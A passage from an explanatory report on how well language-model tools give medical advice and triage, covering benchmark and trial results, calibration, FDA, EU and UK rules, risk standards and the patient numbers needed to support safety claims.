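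Missing information explains some of the poor advice. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms that the physician had recorded, its feedback improved, but the improvement closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. The model may also have assumed the wrong disease rates for Kano, which could explain why it encouraged so many unneeded tests for two of the three conditions. The experiment did not test this explanation, and an instruction to be thorough could also lead to unneeded tests.

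### Advice that leaves things out

Some of the most serious potential errors are omissions, which a clinician cannot notice by checking what the model wrote. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built from 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm it would do. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

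Across 20 recent language models and four search-based clinical tools, following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a necessary test. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than following any of the systems.

Omissions are the errors we would expect from a model that underestimates small risks. For example, it will leave out a scan if it gives a bleed too low a probability. But the models were not asked for probabilities in the benchmark, and the omissions have other possible explanations. Many concerned counselling and follow-up, and the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. The general models did better when prompted to give complete answers, so they had at least some of the missing knowledge. The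 clinical tools that search medical references did better than the general models, which suggests that access to knowledge matters too.

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized experiment in which 101 US physicians each worked through six of the cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Physicians did better with AI than without it, but worse than leading models did alone. When using GPT-5.4, they exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it and left many of its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. If they had added all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and GPT-5.4's.

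By the benchmark's standard, these physicians relied on the model too little. The cases were mostly puzzling outpatient problems of low urgency, so the experiment does not show whether the same physicians would catch a dangerous omission in an emergency.

Calibrated confidence could in principle help clinicians avoid both kinds of mistake by showing when to trust the model and when to check it, but only if they use it. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians work through complex cases. Most used the model to look things up, scanned its answer for one detail that confirmed their view and moved on. They also disliked probabilistic language. Twelve people are too few to establish how clinicians in general behave, but the result is consistent with doctors' long history of not using explicit probabilities. A percentage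 beside each diagnosis may not help much unless the software also explains what it means for the next step.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of calibration. Researchers could do so by showing two groups of clinicians the same diagnoses in the same order, giving one group the model's original probabilities and the other recalibrated ones. Any difference in the clinicians' decisions would then come from the difference in probabilities.

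### Triage without a clinician

A patient who uses a chatbot for triage has no clinician to correct its advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. The tool under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, which were cases of diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) and severe asthma. It over-triaged 65% of the non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

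The tool over-triaged many people with minor problems, so its errors can't be explained simply by it being too reassuring. Part of the pattern comes from the scoring, because the researchers accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency for 24 of the 60 cases but only one level for the emergencies, which left less room for error.

The tool sometimes failed for reasons other than a lack of medical knowledge. DHInsights reports that in one case the tool described signs of early respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised the patient to wait. It erred in choosing what to advise based on its assessment, and a better probability estimate might not have changed that choice.

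The 52% figure is also less solid than it sounds. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that it comes from only four cases, each in 16 versions. In the standard versions of those four, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one. The researchers then ran the same four cases on six leading models and changed the format:

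| Format | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, with a choice of four letters | 17% |
| Patient-style message, with a choice of four letters | 21% |
| Patient-style message, with a free-text answer | 50% |

The evidence is mixed on whether forced choices make models look worse than they are. In an earlier experiment with a newly written asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. On the original cases, free text did worse than forced choice. Every free-text answer counted as under-triage told the patient to get care the same day. The graders classed this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours" because the scale had no option between that and going to the emergency department immediately.

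Same-day care is much safer than waiting two days, but it could still be too slow for someone with ketoacidosis, so the format does not account for all of the risk in the models' advice. In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient first had to check or report. In a real conversation, the patient could reply and get a firmer answer, or might stop reading and stay at home.

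Newer tests suggest the risk varies widely between products. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk respiratory cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%, though each figure comes from only 50 responses. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) found that a tool designed for physicians tended to be cautious. Differences this large between systems built on language models suggest that developers' choices after pretraining matter, including how they weigh missed emergencies against unnecessary visits.

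A test with written cases also leaves out the person who has to act on the advice. Accurate probabilities inside the model don't help if that person overlooks the right suggestion, as many participants in Bean and colleagues' study did.

An autonomous system's confidence can be useful even if it is not a calibrated probability of disease. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a large study in which an autonomous primary care system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of the 1,094 visits that passed a confidence filter, and in 87.0% of the visits that did not. The filter held back 82.1% of the diagnoses that reviewers later judged unrelated to the true one.

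The study included only visits about a single problem for which the clinician had reached a fairly definite diagnosis. That leaves out, for example, a patient whose headache could still be a migraine or a bleed.

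## What safety standards should such systems meet?

As of December 2026, no medical-device law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom explicitly requires a conversational system to output a probability, to be calibrated, or to abstain when its uncertainty is high. The legal requirements depend mainly on who will use the software, what they will use it for, and how much harm an error could do. Most tests that would catch the failures described so far are still proposals.

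### Which software the FDA oversees

In the United States, software for diagnosing or treating disease normally counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. A 2016 law exempts decision support for health professionals that meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing, and it must work from ordinary medical information such as symptoms and test results. It must support a professional's decision without replacing their judgement, and it must let them independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that advises patients directly can't qualify, so an autonomous triage tool counts as a device.

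FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four criteria. This guidance is not binding, and it concerns which products the FDA oversees, not how well they must perform. It replaced a stricter version from September 2022, which a consultancy transcribed under a misleading title in Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022). The main differences are:

| | September 2022 | January 2026 |
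|---|---|---|
| Probability or risk score for a disease | A device | The FDA won't enforce device rules for some, such as a clinician's tool for long-term cardiovascular risk |
| Single recommendation | A device | No enforcement if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Time-critical decision | A device | Still a device, because the clinician has too little time to review the basis |
| Reviewing the basis | Summary of the logic or methods, the data and the validation results | Similar, but a general summary of the approach is enough if it suits the user |

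In its 2022 guidance, the FDA objected to single outputs because of automation bias. It reasoned that a clinician is more likely to accept one answer than to choose critically from a list. The 2026 version omits that argument and mentions automation bias mainly when discussing urgent decisions.

The change matters most for risk estimators, for which calibration is essential. A company can now sell clinicians some of these tools without the FDA checking whether the percentages are right. In the FDA webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain that a tool predicting a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours would still be a device, because a clinician could not review its basis in time. The FDA therefore decides which tools to regulate by urgency and type of data, so a badly calibrated ten-year estimate could go unregulated.

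The FDA's new policy also lets software present a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", but it does not specify a probability. A headache patient with a 2.7% chance of a brain bleed needs a scan, even though a bleed might seem improbable enough to leave out. The rule on urgent decisions might still bring such a tool under FDA oversight, but software that asks about headaches cannot identify at the outset which patients have an emergency. The National Law Review pointed out that the 2022 version of the guidance did not define a time-critical decision, and the 2026 version gives examples without a definition.

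The FDA recommends that the software show what is unknown about the patient, including missing data, so that a clinician can review the basis for its recommendations. For the headache patient, it could display "sudden onset: not asked", and the doctor could then ask the question herself. The FDA also recommends a summary of the software's methods, but this is less useful with a language model, because knowing how developers trained the model does not help a doctor see why it gave a bleed a probability of 1% rather than 2.7%.

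### Duties in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. In all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product before sale. The manufacturer must supply clinical evidence and keep monitoring the product once it is on sale. Meeting these requirements does not guarantee high accuracy on difficult cases. Prof. Valmed has European clearance but got only a third of the cases right in the ALLIANCE trial.

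The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most AI devices that need review by a notified body. Providers must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define in advance, state the system's accuracy in its instructions, keep automatic logs, and design for human oversight. They choose the accuracy measure themselves, so a provider could report only an AUROC. For medical devices, these duties were originally due to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028, so they do not yet apply on either timetable. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a separate high-risk use, with an original date of August 2026. The Commission proposed moving that date to December 2027, so developers of triage software need to check the latest amendments.

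Great Britain regulates medical software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, and since June 2025 manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor products after sale. The regulations contain no test specific to language models. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator, is still working on its approach. At a conference in Boston, British and American regulators discussed how to develop frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

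### Standards for managing risk and reporting studies

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The probability of harm from using a device is different from the probability of disease that a model outputs. A manufacturer can estimate the probability of harm by multiplying the probability that the device puts a patient in danger by the probability that the danger leads to harm. Suppose that, out of 1,000 patients with headaches, software sends home 20 who have an undetected bleed, and half of those 20 suffer serious harm as a result. The probability of serious harm is then 2% × 50%, or 1% per consultation.

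Calibration affects the first step, because these patients would be sent home if a model estimated their risk at 1% instead of 2.7%. A manufacturer that followed ISO 14971 carefully would therefore have to examine calibration near the threshold, although the standard does not explicitly require it. Under the standard, the manufacturer also decides how much risk is acceptable.

It also usefully ranks safety measures, putting safe design first, protective measures second, and information for users last. A program that cannot finish a headache interview without asking about the onset is an example of safe design. A line telling the patient to consult a doctor is only information, so it should be the last resort.

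Two checklists cover how researchers report their studies. TRIPOD-LLM (2025) is for research on language models in health care. Researchers who follow it specify, among other things, the form of the model's output, such as a probability or a category, and explain how they chose any threshold. DECIDE-AI (2022) is for early clinical studies of AI decision support and focuses on safety, errors and how people use the system. Both checklists make weak evidence easier to recognise, but they set no minimum performance, so a study of a badly calibrated model can comply fully by describing the model accurately.

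### What the FDA is considering

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper that comes much closer to the critics' concerns. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* asks for comments on how to assess these products and stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a policy change. A summary by a consultancy, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), lists ten areas in which developers might have to test the finished product, including its configuration, rather than the underlying model alone. Four of them bear on the failures described so far:

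- **Calibration, uncertainty and deferral.** False confidence on contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure.
- **Recognising emergencies.** Testers would measure how long the system takes to escalate as a conversation develops, and would penalise both too little and too much escalation.
- **Gathering information.** Testers would look for missing follow-up questions and for settling on a diagnosis too early.
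- **Robustness.** Testers would repeat the same case, reword it, change the order of the information and lengthen the conversation.

The more independently a product acts and the more serious the consequences of an error could be, the more evidence it would need. The least independent examples include a cardiovascular risk score. That ranking is reasonable if a doctor weighs the score with everything else she knows. But if a hospital's protocol requires a scan for everyone above 2%, the score in effect determines who gets scanned, so the FDA would have to look at how the hospital uses the score as well as what the software displays.

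Confirmation with real or simulated patients would follow these laboratory tests. The least demanding option is a test on past records, and the most demanding is a prospective study. Shadow deployment falls between them. The system runs alongside normal care, but clinicians don't see its output. This would be a good way to check calibration, because the system's advice could not affect the outcomes used to judge it. However, it could not test the questions a system generates for patients unless patients answered them.

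Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a product with a narrower design. A language model holds the conversation, but decisions follow a fixed protocol under a clinician's supervision. MedTech Dive, however, states that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The two accounts may differ on whether a model that only handles conversation counts. UpDoc's division of labour resembles that of MoBayes, although a fixed protocol does not have to calculate a posterior.

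### Testing with missing facts and unequal costs

Current research gives regulators little evidence on which to base safety standards. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of 519 evaluations of language models in health care up to early 2024, of which only 5% used data from real patients. A later review of 4,609 studies found 19 randomized trials with real-world data. Sivanathan and colleagues propose three requirements for any evaluation that could justify autonomous triage.

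Testers should create simulated patients who leave out facts to varying degrees. The tester knows the diagnosis and the right level of urgency, but the system does not. The tester can then measure whether the system asks about a missing fact and, if it doesn't ask, calculate the correct probability. For example, if half of the patients whose headache began suddenly say so unprompted, the probability of a bleed should be 12.6% for a patient who doesn't mention a sudden onset. For a fair comparison, the tester would have to tell the system how forthcoming the patients are.

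**Score what matters for safety.** Sivanathan and colleagues want the score to include under-triage, well-calibrated admissions of ignorance, and the number of turns before the system reaches safe advice. They would judge the system by what it does, because a model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong. The score should also count over-triage, so that a system can't do well simply by sending everyone to hospital. The invented headache patients show how much the choice of score matters, with a missed bleed counting as 49 unneeded scans:

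| Policy for 1,000 patients | Bleeds missed | Unneeded scans | Total harm, in unneeded scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan everyone | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Ask about the onset, then about light if the onset was not sudden | 6 | 224 | 518 |
| Ask only about the onset, and scan only if it was sudden | 20 | 80 | 1,060 |
| Send everyone home | 200 | 0 | 9,800 |

Scanning everyone scores best if only missed bleeds count, but asking both questions scores best on total harm, even though it misses 3% of bleeds. If a missed bleed were worse than 96 unneeded scans, scanning everyone would score best on both measures. Testers therefore have to agree before the test on how many unneeded scans a missed bleed counts for.

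A simulator should pass three checks before it is trusted. The first is whether clinicians can tell simulated conversations from real ones. The second is whether dangerous and unusual cases appear as often as in real life. The third is whether doing well in the simulation predicts doing well with real patients. Until a simulator passes the second and third checks, Sivanathan and colleagues would use it only to screen out bad systems.

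Existing simulators have failed checks like these. The DDXPlus patients used to test MoBayes came from artificially adjusted disease rates, so they would not pass the second. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, simulated patients named a relevant condition far more often than real participants did, so they failed the third. The third check is also the hardest to meet because it requires a study of real patients, which a simulator is supposed to make unnecessary. A simulator is still worth having if one such study can support testing many later versions.

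### Cost, delay and existing care

Companies object that demanding too much evidence would keep useful tools from patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the FDA's idea of judging a system's risk by its independence and consequences, but warns that a poorly designed framework could delay access and discourage investment. Its comments are among more than 500 responses, which give the agency widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

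The FDA has asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which is paid to help companies through FDA review, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of a model on one population and can bankrupt a small company, whereas monitoring continues for as long as the product is in use.

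Monitoring works well for frequent errors, such as a general tendency to overestimate risk, but reveals rare ones much more slowly. Suppose 1% of patients have a must-not-miss diagnosis and the system misses 2% of those, which is one miss per 5,000 patients. If clinicians reviewed 200 randomly chosen conversations a month, they would find a miss about once every two years. By then, many more patients would have gone home with a dangerous disease. Monitoring can therefore supplement, but not replace, testing an autonomous triage system for dangerous misses before launch.

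A stronger objection is that doctors make mistakes too. If they miss 5% of bleeds, a rule banning systems that miss more than 1% would exclude one that misses 2%, and patients would be worse off. The FDA's paper allows for this by suggesting that systems be compared with a typical clinician, or with a panel of clinicians, when a question has no single correct answer.

The right comparison depends on what the patient would otherwise do. A clinic's triage tool may replace a nurse's assessment, while a consumer chatbot may replace a web search or waiting to see if the pain goes away. Comparing services, like testing one against an absolute limit, can take many patients. Reliably distinguishing a service that misses 2% of bleeds from one that misses 5% would take nearly 600 patients with a bleed in each group.

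### A physician's signature as a safeguard

Developers can avoid some of these demands by having a physician approve every decision. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) tests this with g-AMIE, a version of Google's AMIE. g-AMIE interviews the patient but must not give individual medical advice, defined as a diagnosis or a recommendation for that person's care. A second program checks every message for such advice before the patient sees it.

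After the interview, g-AMIE writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician later reviews both alongside the full conversation. The physician can edit the note, approve the message or ask to see the patient, and remains responsible for the decision.

The researchers tested this in 60 scenarios with patient actors. They compared g-AMIE with two groups of clinicians working under the same restrictions. One group was nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and the other was physicians with less than five years of independent practice. g-AMIE took better histories than either group and proposed better diagnoses and plans, and the final decisions after review were also better. Reviewing its work took physicians less time than full consultations had taken in earlier research. Vedadi and colleagues caution that the comparison probably underestimates the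 clinicians, because they were working in an unfamiliar way.

The experiment supports this design for routine care but does not show how often a reviewer would catch a dangerous omission. One g-AMIE note reproduced in the paper does not mention that the patient may need hospital care. A reviewer who missed that omission would show the kind of automation bias that the FDA's guidance describes as "failing to act because of not being prompted to do so". Clinicians in the Kenyan and American studies often failed to make good use of a model's advice, so developers should not assume that clinicians will reliably correct its mistakes.

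A reviewer's signature also reduces risk less than it may seem to. Suppose g-AMIE left the dangerous diagnosis out of its notes for 5% of the patients who had one. If reviewers caught 60% of these omissions, 2% of the patients would still be missed. To bring that below 1%, reviewers would have to catch more than 80%. They would probably do worst when the interview itself was incomplete, because a transcript with no question about the onset of a headache contains nothing to contradict a diagnosis of migraine. A developer could measure the catch rate by removing important findings or diagnoses from some notes and counting how often reviewers notice.

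g-AMIE stops testing its list of diagnoses once its confidence in a diagnosis is high or it reaches a limit on the number of turns, so it could stop while a bleed is still possible, as MoBayes could. The review also happens after the conversation, and the ban on individual advice, taken literally, would prevent the system from telling a patient with a suspected bleed to go to hospital at once. A real service would need an exception for emergencies, and deciding to use it would be autonomous triage.

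### How many patients a safety claim needs

Showing that errors are rare requires a large test. Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a system misses fewer than 1% of must-not-miss diagnoses. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of no misses in n such cases would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299, so the developer needs about 300 must-not-miss cases with no misses. If 1% of patients have such a condition, the developer would need about 30,000 unselected patients to find 300 cases.

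Even a good system would often fail that test. If its true miss rate were 0.5%, half the limit, it would get through 299 cases without a miss only 22% of the time. A larger test can allow a few misses and is fairer to good systems:

| Misses allowed | Must-not-miss cases needed | Unselected patients needed | Chance that a system with a 0.5% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 29,900 | 22% |
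| 1 | 473 | 47,300 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 62,800 | 39% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 104,900 | 57% |

The developer must choose the number of allowed misses in advance. Otherwise it could keep adding patients until the result happened to be favourable.

Testers also have to find out what happened to patients the system sent home, since a missed bleed may be discovered only when the patient collapses or visits another hospital. Combining results across diseases also hides uncertainty about the rare ones. If the 300 cases included only three of one rare disease and the system caught all three, its true miss rate for that disease could still be as high as 63%.

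Hospitals could find 300 cases much sooner by recruiting patients with confirmed bleeds or taking cases from their records, but they would need a separate sample of ordinary patients to measure over-triage. Records also pose a problem for testing conversational systems, because a clinician has already asked the questions. Interviewing patients after diagnosis is not equivalent to interviewing them before it, because by then they know that the sudden onset was important.

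### Measurable criteria for each use

The appropriate tests depend on whether the system assists a clinician, estimates a risk or carries out triage alone. The last column of the table shows which criteria are law and which are proposals by the FDA or by Sivanathan and colleagues. Criteria marked "inferred" follow from the calibration research and the calculations for the headache patients, and no regulator has adopted them.

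| Criterion | Assistant | Risk estimator | Autonomous triage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration near the threshold | Only if it shows probabilities | About 400 local patients with estimates near the threshold | The same for each dangerous disease, with data from several hospitals if needed | Testing calibration: proposed. Local test near the threshold: inferred |
| Under-triage | How often a must-not-miss diagnosis is absent from its list and from the clinician's plan | Share of patients with the disease who fall below the threshold | Miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, reported with over-triage | Scoring both errors: proposed. 1% limit: inferred |
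| Accuracy at stated coverage | Accuracy of the advice shown, and how often it appears | Accuracy for patients who get an estimate, and their share of all patients | Accuracy and misses among patients it handles alone, and outcomes for the rest | Inferred |
| Stability under rewording | Dangerous diagnoses stay on the list | Estimate stays on the same side of the threshold | Urgency stays the same | Rewording tests: proposed. These measures: inferred |
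| Audit trail | Findings used and findings missing | Also the probability, threshold and model version | Also the full conversation and the reason for stopping | Logs: EU law for high-risk systems, once it applies. Contents listed here: inferred |
| Monitoring after updates | Repeat tests for omissions | Recheck local calibration | Repeat emergency cases and follow up patients sent home | Monitoring after sale: law in the EU and UK. Repeat testing: proposed. Tests listed here: inferred |

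The figure of 400 patients comes from the headache example. If a model estimated a 1% risk of a bleed for each of 400 patients, a hospital would expect four bleeds. If their true risk were 2.7%, it would find about 11 on average, and a standard statistical test would detect the error roughly four times in five. All 400 must have estimates near the threshold, so the hospital may need to follow several thousand patients to find them. A clinic that saw 74 patients near the threshold each year would need more than five years to reach 400.

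Stability tests should check whether rewording a message changes the action, not how much it changes the predicted probability. Testers should therefore include many patients near the threshold, where a small change in probability is most likely to change the action.

An assistant doesn't need to meet the 1% miss-rate limit on its own if the clinician reliably finds what it leaves out. The important measure is how often the clinician and the assistant together miss a dangerous disease, compared with the clinician working alone. A developer that relies on the clinician's judgement to justify lighter testing should have evidence that clinicians catch the assistant's omissions in practice.

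All of these results hold only until the system is updated. A service with 1,000 consultations a week would need 30 weeks to see 30,000 patients, and the company that supplies its language model might replace the model before the test was finished. Innolitics advises developers to negotiate contracts that let them keep a fixed version and require notice of changes. A developer can then run a new version on stored conversations before switching. This can show whether the new version interprets the same answers differently, but not whether it still asks about a sudden onset, because the old version chose the questions. Testing that requires new conversations with real patients or with simulated patients that have passed the checks Sivanathan and colleagues describe.
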